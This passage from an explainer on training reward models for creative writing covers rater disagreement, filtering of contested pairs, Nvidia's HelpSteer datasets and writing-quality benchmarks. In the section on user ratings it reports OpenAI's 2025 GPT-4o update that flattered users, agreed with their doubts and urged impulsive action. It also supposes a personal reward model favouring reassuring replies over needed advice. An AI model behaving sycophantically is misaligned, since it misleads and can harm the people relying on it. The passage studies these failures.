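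Kappa puts a similar limit on a whole dataset. None of the studies cited here states this limit, but it follows from the definition of kappa. Let d be the distance between p and one half, so that the best accuracy on a pair is 1/2 + d. Two randomly chosen readers make the same choice with probability:

p² + (1 − p)² = 1/2 + 2d²

If a coin toss decides which text is called A, chance agreement is 1/2, and kappa over all the pairs is:

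kappa = (average of (1/2 + 2d²) − 1/2) / (1/2) = 4 × average of d²

An average can never exceed the square root of the average square, so the average of d is at most √(kappa / 4). This gives:

accuracy ceiling = 1/2 + average of d ≤ (1 + √kappa) / 2

The ceiling is this high only if raters disagree equally on every pair. If they are unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, the ceiling falls to (1 + kappa) / 2, the lowest possible value for a given kappa.

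When general readers judged the quality of prompted AI text for Chakrabarty and colleagues, their agreement had a kappa of 0.08. A single score shared by all these readers could predict at most about 64% of their choices, and that maximum could be as low as 54%. The experts had a kappa of 0.41, which raises the maximum to about 82%. A reward model that predicts 64% of choices could be excellent for the general readers but poor for the experts.

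These figures assume that the raters voted independently, couldn't declare a tie, and came from the same population as the readers whose choices the model has to predict. They also assume that each text was equally likely to be called A. In that study the options were "human" and "AI", and the experts leaned heavily towards "human". Using raw agreement avoids this last assumption:

accuracy ceiling ≤ 1/2 + √((agreement − 1/2) / 2)

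The experts' raw agreement of about 77% gives a maximum of 87%, and the general readers' 55% gives 66%.

The limit applies to predicting individual choices. A perfect model could always predict which text most people prefer, but developers seldom know which one that is. If 60% of readers prefer A, a majority of a three-person panel will prefer A only 65% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to a single inconsistent rater. If she repeats her choice 68% of the time, as people did in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, even a model built for her alone can't predict more than about 80% of her choices. If she remembers some of her earlier answers, the real limit is lower. Knowing each person's taste can therefore improve accuracy by at most the difference between the limit for a personal model and the limit for a model shared by all raters.

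### Why agreed pairs flatter a benchmark

Many developers discard contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues point out that the public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out responses on which raters strongly disagreed. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that WritingPreferenceBench keeps a pair only if at least two of three raters agree and the scores differ by at least one point.

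Such a filter can create the appearance of agreement where there is very little. Imagine 1,000 pairs of stories, each of which divides readers 60–40. A developer shows every pair to three readers and keeps only the unanimous ones. By chance, all three readers will pick the more popular story in about 216 pairs and the less popular one in about 64. The remaining 280 pairs have a kappa of 1, but a new reader would agree with their labels only about 55% of the time.

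Raters disagree more on some pairs than on others, so filtering out disagreement also removes the hardest pairs. Hwang and colleagues compared an automatic scoring method with their experts' rankings. It agreed with 51.6% of all the experts' judgements. The same method agreed with 62.4% when the researchers kept only the pairs on which the experts agreed, because those pairs were easier to judge.

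A filtered benchmark can test whether a reward model recognises a clear difference, but not how it scores pairs like the two dog openings, which a policy may produce constantly during training.

### How standard reward models treat contested pairs

A reward model could show that raters disagree about a pair of texts by giving the two similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested whether standard models do this. They used a measure called AUROC, which here is the chance that a model's scores are closer together on a random pair that raters disagreed on than on a random pair they agreed on. Guessing would give 50%. The standard models, including two large ones that were among the best at the time, scored between 40% and 49%.

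Most developers train only on the majority's choice, which removes Ruth's vote before the model can learn from it. Training on every vote would keep hers, and should pull the score gap for the dog story towards 0.69. When Zhang and colleagues trained models this way, it didn't help the models identify contested pairs, and mostly made them less confident about every pair. On agreed pairs in MultiPref, the average predicted share for the preferred response fell from 79% to 67%. The models evidently hadn't learned to tell from the texts alone whether people would disagree about a new pair.

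LLM judges were no better at recognizing disagreement. With one common set of instructions, a judge declared a winner in 73% of the MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, and in 76% of the pairs where some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. A policy trained on such verdicts learns to write for one group of raters, without any signal that others disagreed.

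### What the votes add up to

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved what a single score represents when raters have different tastes. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a vote but doesn't appear in the model's input, such as the rater's identity. The Bradley–Terry formula ranks texts by their *Borda count*, the average share of votes that a text wins against each of the others, if votes are unlimited and every pair of texts is compared equally often.

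Suppose the dog story has a third opening, which lists the dog's pedigree. Three of five readers rank the vet's counter first, the funeral second and the pedigree last. The other two rank the funeral first, the pedigree second and the vet's counter last.

| Opening | Against vet's counter | Against funeral | Against pedigree | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vet's counter | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
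| Funeral | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Pedigree | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The vet's counter wins both direct comparisons, but the reward model gives the funeral the highest score because everyone prefers it to the pedigree. If the developer removes the pedigree from the dataset, the vet's counter scores highest. A story's reward therefore depends partly on which other stories the raters saw. The theorem describes an ideal case, since real datasets rarely compare every text with every other, but it shows that even perfect training doesn't always give the majority's favourite the highest score.

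Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that Borda count gives voters a reason to lie. If the three fans of the vet's counter claimed to prefer the pedigree to the funeral, the funeral's count would drop to 40% and their favourite would win. Paid raters have little reason to lie, but users who want a chatbot to change might have one.

Votes don't show how much the choice matters to the voter. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to stop mentioning the grant, which slightly pleases most users and badly harms a few. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit to users from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Likewise, the vote of a reader who has found her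 favourite story of the year counts no more than the vote of a reader who slightly prefers the other story.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to predict a range of scores for each text. In one version, the model outputs an average score μ and a spread σ, and the chance that a rater prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Here Φ converts its input into a probability, as the sigmoid does, but uses the normal distribution. Suppose A's average is one point higher than B's. If both spreads are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of raters will choose A. If both spreads are 2, it predicts 64%. Training works as before. Another version assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of score levels, so it can represent a text that people either love or hate.

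The researchers tested both versions on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, without telling the model which standard each rater had used. In the averages-and-spreads version, the texts explained 89% of the variation in predicted scores for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% for the two combined. The model's predictions therefore reflected the use of more than one standard in the combined votes.

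Knowing the spread also lets a developer be cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues gave their models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. When the researchers compared responses by the score at the bottom 1% of each predicted range, the rate fell to 20% with one version and 13% with the other. Accuracy at recognising helpful responses dropped by about two percentage points. The improvement depended on using these low scores, since ranking responses by their average scores gave rates of 31% and 32%, worse than the ordinary model.

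The same caution could be a mistake for fiction. It would penalise any story that a few readers hate, even if many others love it, and steer the policy towards writing that offends nobody. A developer could instead use the spread in ratings to decide when to offer a user two different stories.

Zhang and colleagues improved the method by training on how strongly each rater preferred a response and by accounting for raters' tendency to score similar responses alike. On their test for contested pairs, the new model reached 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. A model that predicted the share of raters giving each score from 1 to 5 reached 65% on HelpSteer2. These gains are useful but modest. The new model was no better at predicting individual votes, getting 66.4% right on MultiPref against the ordinary model's 66.3%. It still makes one prediction for all raters, so the highest accuracy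 it could reach is unchanged.

### Giving the model the reader as well as the text

Raising the ceiling requires information about who is reading. A *rater-conditioned* reward model takes a description u of the rater along with the text, and its loss becomes:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen, u) − r(rejected, u))

The funeral opening can now score high for Ruth and low for Tom. The description might be a questionnaire, or a list of numbers that another network computes from the rater's earlier choices. A developer could also combine several fixed scores with different weights for each user, as the literary magazine and the children's reading app did earlier, or train a separate model for every reader.

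*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested this last approach. Sixty readers, recruited online, each compared 100 pairs of 150-word passages from novels, poems, amateur stories and AI writing. Three readers judged each pair, and their average kappa was 0.14. At that level of agreement, a single score shared by all readers could predict at most about 69% of individual choices. For each reader, the researchers trained a small language model on 90 choices and tested it on the other ten. These personal models predicted 75.8% of the test choices, and about 70% when trained on only 15. A single model trained on the majority's choices predicted the majority's choice 67.7% of the time, and an LLM judge given no examples did about as well.

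The personal models appear to have exceeded the accuracy limit for a shared model, but the 75.8% is probably too high. The researchers tested each model at ten stages of its training, on the same ten pairs, and reported the best result. Someone who guessed all ten pairs by coin toss, ten separate times, would average about 74% on their best attempt. Successive stages of one model are much more alike than separate coin tosses, so picking the best stage must have raised the score by less than this, but it could still account for much of the personal models' lead. Each test of the shared model used about 200 pairs, so luck could affect its score far less. A simpler kind of personal model, tested without picking a best stage, was right about 62% of the time.

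The readers also had some tastes in common, despite a kappa of only 0.14. As a group, they liked suspense and vivid sensory detail, and disliked repetition and fragmented sentences. Only six of the 60 chose human writing more often than AI writing, though the human passages were random excerpts from longer works, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Most readers had mild preferences, but one liked dialogue so much more than the others did that this reader formed a group of one in the analysis.

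#### Asking people about their taste

A questionnaire would be a much easier way to learn a reader's taste. Chung and colleagues asked their readers about their favourite genres, their reasons for reading and the qualities they valued in a text. When the researchers added these answers to the language model's input, it predicted only 54% of choices correctly. The best questionnaire-based method, which started from weights common to all readers and adjusted them slightly for each one, reached 62% for familiar readers and 63% for new ones. Since it predicted new readers' choices just as well, it had probably learned mainly what readers have in common.

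Lin and colleagues found something similar when they adjusted a language model to imitate each of their nine business experts, using a few examples and a description of the expert's background. Adding the expert's own account of their criteria made the imitation less accurate for seven of them, by as much as 13 percentage points. The experts had described their criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalising. They may also have relied on judgement they couldn't put into words. Innovativeness, the criterion closest to creativity, was the hardest to imitate. The model matched the experts' exact scores on it 4% of the time, compared with 36% for technical validity.

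#### Too little data, and too much agreement

Choices are better evidence than questionnaires, but most users make very few. In *Rushes*, Xu, Leandro and colleagues collected 44,226 choices from 8,167 players of interactive story games, or about five per player. That is well short of the 15 that gave Chung and colleagues useful results, let alone 90. A developer can get around this by grouping people with similar tastes. *The Reader is the Metric* fits a separate model to each reader to find which features of a story matter most to that reader, then groups readers into profiles. A new user would only need to make enough choices to show which profile fits, though no profile would fit someone as unusual as the lover of dialogue.

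A personal reward model also reinforces its reader's existing taste. If Ruth's model learns that she likes rain, the policy will write stories with more rain for her. She will then be choosing between two such stories, so her votes can no longer show that she might have enjoyed something else. The risk is more serious in conversation. The man whose dog won't eat may prefer replies that tell him not to worry, and a model of his taste would reward those replies even when the dog needs treatment.

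Chung and colleagues didn't use their models to generate stories, so they couldn't see whether this happens. A developer could reduce the risk by sometimes showing Ruth a story that her model scores low, and by letting personal scores influence the style of a reply but not its advice.

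## How do developers turn ratings of conversations into reward models?

Developers of general chatbots normally train one reward model for everybody rather than a model of Ruth's taste, so they need a single label for each pair of replies and have to decide whose votes determine it. In the published cases, developers differ in whom they hire, how many people judge each reply, and what they do when those people disagree.

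### Two programmes from 2022

To train InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the rating company Scale AI. As Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applicants first took a test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model responses and wrote answers to delicate prompts. OpenAI mostly chose people who agreed with its researchers on at least 75% of the flags and rankings. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one person judge each set.

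The screened raters agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. A second group, which OpenAI used only to evaluate the finished models, hadn't taken the screening test and agreed on about 77%. So the test didn't seem to make the ratings more consistent, though it may have selected people who shared the researchers' sense of what was sensitive. By the formula in the previous section, 73% agreement means that a single score shared by all raters could predict at most about 84% of choices. OpenAI's reward models predicted 72% of choices by raters whose votes were in the training data, and 70% of choices by raters whose votes weren't.

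Anthropic gave its raters much more freedom, largely leaving them to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers chat with a model about whatever they liked. At each turn, the model offered two replies, the worker chose the more helpful one, and the conversation continued from there. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. Anthropic selected workers by reading samples of their writing, without checking whether their choices matched anyone else's.

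The researchers later compared their own choices with the crowd workers' and agreed only about 63% of the time. Like any outside raters, they had to guess what each worker had wanted, so the disagreement doesn't prove the workers chose badly. Anthropic's reward models predicted new choices correctly roughly 70% of the time.

### Nvidia's HelpSteer data

Nvidia has documented its ratings in more detail in a series of public datasets. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 raters in the United States took a training course and then a test on 35 sample responses. They were professional raters because a company trained them for the job, not because they knew about writing. One rater judged each response, and at least two people reviewed each rating.

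The raters scored the five general attributes mentioned earlier, including helpfulness and verbosity. Nvidia's dataset has no labels for creativity or humour, which the older Open Assistant dataset included.

The next round used about 1,000 raters. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had at least three people rate each response, because they had found that agreement between raters mattered a great deal for training. If the three scores for helpfulness were more than two points apart, two more people rated the response. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, in which a disagreement of four points counts sixteen times as much as a disagreement of one point. It rose considerably over the project:

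| Attribute | Early ratings | After improvements | After final filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Some of this rise reflects better rating. Nvidia and Scale AI clarified the instructions on awkward cases, such as whether a reply that contradicts an earlier turn should lose points for coherence. But they also removed raters who often disagreed with others, kept only the three closest ratings of each response, and then dropped the samples on which even those three were far apart, about 10% of the total. These steps raise kappa whether or not the discarded ratings were mistakes. In total, the two companies discarded about half the ratings they had collected.

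Raters' alpha for coherence, a measure of their agreement, stayed low partly because nearly all the responses were coherent, averaging 3.6 out of 4, so the scores varied little. The French raters' alpha for repetition was low for the same reason.

These raters' helpfulness scores correlated at 0.94 with correctness and at only 0.06 with verbosity, so "helpful" meant almost the same thing to them as "correct." That makes sense for a question about tax, but a story can be correct only in the sense that it does what the prompt asked, and both openings of the dog story do that.

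#### What filtering for agreement removes

The HelpSteer2 raters also compared the two responses to each prompt, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) published those comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Raters chose whether one response was "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, which the researchers recorded as −1, −2 or −3 if raters preferred the first response and +1, +2 or +3 if they preferred the second. Raters could reject both responses as invalid but couldn't declare a tie, because Nvidia wanted them to look closely at small differences.

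The raw comparisons had a weighted kappa of 0.49. The researchers then kept the three closest ratings of each pair and discarded the pair if those three still spanned more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.84. They averaged the three ratings, rounded to the nearest whole number, and discarded every pair that came out at zero. This brought kappa to 0.88. Here is what the procedure would do with some possible votes on the dog story, where negative numbers favour the vet's counter:

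| Ratings | Three closest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, +1 | −1, −1, +1 | Averages −0.33, rounds to 0, discarded |
| −2, −2, +1 | −2, −2, +1 | Spans three points, discarded |
| −3, −1, +2, +3 | −1, +2, +3 | Spans four points, discarded |
| −2, −2, −1, +2, +3 | −2, −2, −1 | Kept as "vet's counter is better" |

If Ines and Tom slightly prefer the vet's counter and Ruth slightly prefers the funeral, their combined rating rounds to zero, as it does for any split between slight preferences, so the pair never reaches the reward model. If either side feels more strongly, the two-point rule excludes the pair. So on every pair that trains the model, all the ratings Nvidia kept favour the same side.

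The last row is more worrying because a three-to-two split becomes a unanimous verdict. When five people choose between two texts, at least three always agree, so finding three who agree is no evidence that the text pleased everyone. As with the filtered story pairs in the previous section, a kappa calculated after such a selection is a poor guide to how a new reader would vote. It also can't be compared with the kappas for general readers and experts on unfiltered excerpts in the "Readers Prefer" study.

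The two discarding rules remove about 30% of the pairs. Wang and colleagues argue that when raters disagree, nobody can be confident which label is right. That is a good reason to drop a pair if one rater missed a factual error. But if Ruth simply likes the funeral, dropping the pair leaves the model with no evidence that readers differ.

#### What the raters of HelpSteer3 were told

Nvidia used the same filter for its largest round of comparisons, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions produced 40,476 usable pairs, and the weighted kappa after filtering was 0.89. Two companies supplied the raters. Scale AI's raters mostly called one response clearly better, while Translated's, who judged the replies in languages other than English, expressed weak preferences much more often. The researchers suspect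 that Scale AI's training encouraged strong judgements, though Translated's prompts may also have been easier.

Wang and colleagues open the paper by naming creativity, pace and plot as qualities that a program can't check. Under the published instructions, however, their raters scored roughly the same five attributes as before, and had to rank responses by overall helpfulness first, then correctness, coherence, length and complexity. Raters could count creativity under overall helpfulness, which covers anything the other attributes miss, but nothing reminded them to. They were to choose "slightly better" for minor differences and matters of personal preference. If two responses seemed tied, they were to slightly prefer the shorter one.

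Raters also had to skip any prompt that called for more than 2,000 words, which rules out most magazine-length short stories. They had to skip requests for medical advice, including what to do about feeling depressed, and even a request for a fictional dialogue between a psychologist and a patient who self-harms. A reward model trained on this data therefore learns little about long fiction or the kind of messages the three psychiatrists disagreed on.

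The conversations are also only partly real. Nvidia kept the users' messages but had models of its choice rewrite the chatbot's earlier replies, to avoid using text from ChatGPT. As a result, the man in the conversation about the dog might say "she only sniffed at it" after a reply that no longer mentions chicken. The researchers looked at about a hundred conversations and found that such mismatches were rare. Raters judged only the last reply, but they had to check it against earlier turns for repetitions and contradictions.

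#### How good are the resulting reward models?

Wang and colleagues trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on HelpSteer2 and on three older datasets. They tested the results on RewardBench, a collection of pairs with a known better response:

| Training data | RewardBench overall | Hard chat pairs | Older preference datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% | 80.3% | 66.5% |
| Open Assistant | 79.1% | 59.2% | 66.7% |
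| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | 73.9% | 54.6% | 68.8% |
| HelpSteer | 66.1% | 59.7% | 67.7% |

The overall score leaves out the last column, which covers test pairs from earlier collections of human choices. HelpSteer2 is very slightly behind in that column and far ahead in all the others. This is partly because the older pairs include some of Anthropic's own, and because their labels are noisy, which lowers every model's score. But it's also what one would expect if careful filtering makes a model better at recognising clear differences and no better at predicting an ordinary person's vote. HelpSteer2 had both better responses to rate and stricter quality control, so the table can't show how much the filtering contributed.

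Nvidia later found a way to use the strength of each preference. Instead of requiring a wider gap between the scores, as Meta had done for Llama 2, Wang and colleagues multiplied the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss by the strength m, which is 1, 2 or 3:

loss = −m × log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

This raised the RewardBench score from 91.5% to 92.7%, while Meta's method made no difference overall. First training the model on the helpfulness scores raised the result to 93.7%, and further adjusting its weights raised it to 94.1%. Nvidia also used this loss for HelpSteer3-Preference. Its instructions class personal preference as "slightly better", so a pair that differs only in style gets one third the weight of a pair in which one response is much better.

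By 2025 the best models scored above 95% on RewardBench, and Nvidia moved to harder tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. A model trained on the English comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference scored 79.9% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, and one trained only on the comparisons in other languages scored 82.4% and 69.4%. Generative reward models did somewhat better, with the best scoring 84.2% and 75.1%, but they needed over a hundred times as much computing for each judgement. These tests cover mathematics, code, safety and reasoning, as well as factual errors that test makers inserted into good replies, sometimes by changing a single word. A high score doesn't show that a reward model can recognise a dull ending.

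### Do written reasons help?

Raters for the HelpSteer comparisons also had to explain their choices. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write such explanations before giving its verdict. It scored 88.1% on RewardBench, compared with 90.0% for the same kind of model trained to output only the verdict. They suggest that the model may find its own ways of telling responses apart that work better than people's explanations. They also warn that their dataset was small, with about 6,600 pairs, and that raters wrote the explanations in whatever form they liked.

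In the next round, raters wrote feedback on each response as well as on the comparison. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected critiques of 50 to 250 words from more than 7,000 people. Other raters then edited the responses to fix the problems the critics had pointed out. Early on, many editors ignored the feedback and changed whatever they disliked, so Nvidia had them redo the work. The researchers again kept only the three critics whose overall verdicts were closest, because a lone dissenter was usually mistaken. That may well hold for questions of fact, but when only one reader of a story complains about a cliché, the others could simply have read too little to recognize it.

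Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use these critiques to train generative reward models. The usual training rewards a model when its verdict matches the human label. With only two possible verdicts, a model can often be right for bad reasons, which training then reinforces. *EnGRICH* therefore also rewards the model for mentioning what a careful human critic would have mentioned.

The procedure needs two helper models, which the developer can discard after training. One reads a pair of responses and lists the points that a good critique should cover. It learns to do this from 12,000 pairs with human critiques, which another language model, Qwen3.7-Max, has converted into lists of points. The other helper checks the reward model's critique against the list and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With m, u and e as the numbers of each, the critique's score is:

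q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Suppose the list for the dog story has five points, and the critique gets three right, omits one and misstates one. Then q is 6 / (6 + 1 + 2), or 0.67. The reward is 0 if the verdict is wrong and 1 plus a multiple of q if it is right, so a good critique can't compensate for a wrong verdict. If all of the model's attempts at a pair reach the wrong verdict, they all get the same reward of 0. The model then revises one attempt after seeing the points it missed, but not the correct verdict.

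The helpers can also list points for pairs that have no human critique, which lets Li and colleagues use another 48,000 pairs with labels only. They tested the method with two base models on two writing benchmarks (LitBench and WQ-Arena, both based on work that the next section covers) and five general ones. The last column averages the general scores:

| Base model | Training | LitBench | WQ-Arena | General benchmarks |
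|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 62.8% | 55.5% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitating human critiques | 60.5% | 56.6% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning on labels | 63.3% | 56.1% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | EnGRICH | 65.7% | 61.2% | 71.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | None | 67.0% | 59.6% | 63.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Imitating human critiques | 63.8% | 61.5% | 66.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Reinforcement learning on labels | 66.7% | 61.9% | 68.7% |
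| Gemma 3 12B | EnGRICH | 69.6% | 65.2% | 71.5% |

EnGRICH scores about three points higher on average than reinforcement learning on labels alone, with a slightly larger gain on writing than on the general tests. Imitating the critics made both models worse at LitBench, which fits Nvidia's experience with written explanations. EnGRICH's gain on LitBench is less secure than it looks in the table, because Gemma reached 69.3% when trained on the labels alone with direct preference optimisation, which skips reinforcement learning.

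Using the new reward only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques gave Gemma an average of 67.4% across all seven benchmarks, the same as with labels alone. The improvement came from extending the critics' habits to the other 48,000 pairs. The method worked better with more human critiques, but some of the improvement may be due to Qwen3.7-Max, which picked out the critics' main points.

The extra reward for good critiques most clearly improved the reasons Gemma gave for its verdicts. Without the reward, 26% of Gemma's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 pairs came with reasoning that largely failed to match the human critic's, as judged by GPT-5.5. With the reward, 17% did.

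### When users do the rating

Users supply much cheaper ratings when they click thumbs up or thumbs down. Unlike paid raters, they have no instructions to follow, don't have to explain their ratings, and click only when they feel like it.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to its existing training signals. It had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the clicks probably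 made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests. The company then gave it to a small number of users and looked at their clicks, their choices between replies shown side by side, and how much they used it. The users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, employees who spend time talking to each new model, said that it "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company gave the users' response more weight than the testers' unease and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

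The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

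Ratings of single replies don't account for what happens later, and this weakness affects paid raters as much as users. A man may give a thumbs up to a reply that says his sick dog can wait another week, and nobody asks him to rate it again once the dog is worse.

But the episode doesn't show that the clicks alone caused the problem. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no result for the same update trained without the clicks. The episode also doesn't show that paid ratings would have been safer, because OpenAI doesn't say what its main reward signal consists of. Judging one reply at a time wasn't the only reason the warning signs were missed, since the user tests also measured how much people used the model, and those results were encouraging too. The expert testers deserve some credit for noticing that something was off, but a vague feeling is hard to weigh against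 a favourable test. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over such concerns even when the numbers look good, and to test for sycophancy before each release.

### Who rates the stories?

Nvidia has disclosed an unusual amount about its raters. For HelpSteer3-Preference, raters of scientific replies needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed experience as software engineers, and raters of replies in languages other than English had to be fluent in the language. The paper puts stories under "General", the only category without such a requirement. About 57% of the raters in that category were in the United States and 17% in Britain. Nvidia doesn't say whether any of them had a background in writing. It reports agreement among raters only for the category as a whole, not for fiction separately.

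OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update gives much less detail. It describes the expert testers as experienced model designers who know the company's written principles well, but doesn't state how many there were or whether any had worked in writing or counselling. Nor does it explain who supplies the human judgements behind OpenAI's other reward signals, what instructions those people follow or how often they agree.

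Wang and colleagues point out that Meta, too, gave few details beyond saying that Llama 2 learned from more than a million comparisons and that Llama 3 used ten million examples for fine-tuning and preference training. The only evidence they could cite that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire human specialists was job advertisements and rating companies' customer lists, which don't show who decides which of two poems is better.

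## Can a reward model learn literary quality from experts' edits or readers' votes?

Several research teams have trained reward models specifically for creative writing and published where their labels come from. The labels come from professional writers' edits to paragraphs, readers' upvotes for stories on a website, and pairs constructed so that one story ought to be better. The teams were looking for cheaper signs of quality than expert votes on tens of thousands of stories, which none of them paid for. At the TTCW study's rate of about $20 per story, having one expert read each of the 50,309 stories one team used would have cost about a million dollars.

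### Four training examples from one edit

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, hired 18 professional writers to edit paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers took human-written paragraphs from five respected publications, worked out an instruction that could have produced each one, and gave the instruction to a model. The writers then edited the model's paragraph and sorted its problems into seven categories, such as cliché and unnecessary exposition. The resulting dataset, LAMP (Language model Authored, Manually Polished), initially had 1,057 paragraphs and 8,035 edits and later grew to 1,282 paragraphs. Each paragraph has a quality score from 1 to 10 for the draft and another for the edited version.

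In one LAMP paragraph, the narrator sits in a car in heavy rain, waiting for a phone call. Among other changes, the editor cut a clause in which the rain keeps time with the narrator's heartbeat. The score rose from 3.3 to 7.0.

A reward model can learn more precisely from edits than from votes what made a text better. The two openings of the dog story differ in setting, mood and length, so a vote for the one at the vet's counter could be due to any of these differences. An edited paragraph keeps much of the draft's wording, so whatever makes it better must be among the editor's changes. It can also be labeled as better than the draft without a vote, provided that the editor did improve it. Chakrabarty and colleagues checked whether editing improved paragraphs by having writers rank different versions. The writers generally preferred paragraphs edited by another writer to those edited by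 a language model, and liked the unedited drafts least.

The same team used LAMP to train the Writing Quality Reward Model (WQRM). Suppose the funeral opening of the dog story has a score of 3, and an editor raises it to 6 by cutting the paragraph about rain to one sentence. Chakrabarty and colleagues would turn this edit into four training examples:

| What the model reads | What it should answer |
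|---|---|
| Draft, then edited version | The second is better |
| Edited version, then draft | The first is better |
| Draft alone | 3 |
| Edited version alone | 6 |

The pairwise examples include both orders so that the model can't do well by always choosing the second text. For the scalar examples, the loss is the squared error:

loss = (predicted score − given score)²

If the model scores both versions 5, the loss is 4 for the draft and 1 for the edited version. The Bradley–Terry scores described earlier have no fixed zero, but these scores are tied to the 1–10 scale, so a score of 4 can be interpreted without comparing it to a second text.

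The researchers used 1,000 of the paragraphs for training, compared with about 40,000 pairs in Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference. Their best model was based on ModernBERT-Large, a small model that processes text but doesn't generate it, and it beat versions based on the far larger Llama 3.1 70B. It scored 74.3% on the team's own benchmark when trained on all four kinds of example, 73.4% with only the scalar examples, and 67.7% with only the pairwise ones. It seems to have learned more from the scores than from the comparisons.

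### What the 74.3% consists of

The Writing Quality Benchmark combines five datasets. Here are the results for WQRM, the general reward model Skywork-Reward, the AI-text detector Pangram and OpenAI's reasoning model o3:

| Dataset | What is compared | Source of the label | Judgements | WQRM | Skywork | Pangram | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | *New Yorker* paragraph and an AI imitation | Assumption that the author's is better | 1,120 | 99.8% | 90.3% | 100.0% | 67.7% |
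| Art or Artifice | The stories from the TTCW study | Experts' rankings | 144 | 80.6% | 68.1% | 72.6% | 85.4% |
| LAMP test set | Versions of an AI paragraph | Writers' rankings | 1,206 | 72.6% | 54.2% | 56.5% | 41.4% |
| Style Mimic | Well-known author and an MFA writer's imitation | Assumption that the author's is better | 300 | 67.3% | 34.0% | 47.3% | 67.5% |
| LM Arena | Two chatbots' responses | Votes by the site's users | 1,959 | 51.0% | 55.8% | 48.4% | 59.6% |
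| Average | | | 4,729 | 74.3% | 60.5% | 65.0% | 64.3% |

Skywork scores 93% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can recognise helpful and correct answers, but only 60.5% here, so doing well on RewardBench evidently doesn't make it good at judging prose.

But the average makes WQRM look better than it is because it gives each dataset equal weight, so the 1,120 judgements in Synthetic Mirror count as much as the 1,959 from LM Arena. If every judgement counted equally, WQRM would score 70.0% and Skywork 62.6%, which roughly halves the gap between them.

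Synthetic Mirror is also nearly solved. Pangram does not measure quality, but it gets every pair right because the dataset always labels the human text as better. Without this dataset, WQRM averages 67.9%, o3 63.5% and Pangram 56.2%. The LAMP test set favours WQRM too, since it comes from the same project as the training data. On the three remaining datasets, o3 averages 70.8% and WQRM 66.3%.

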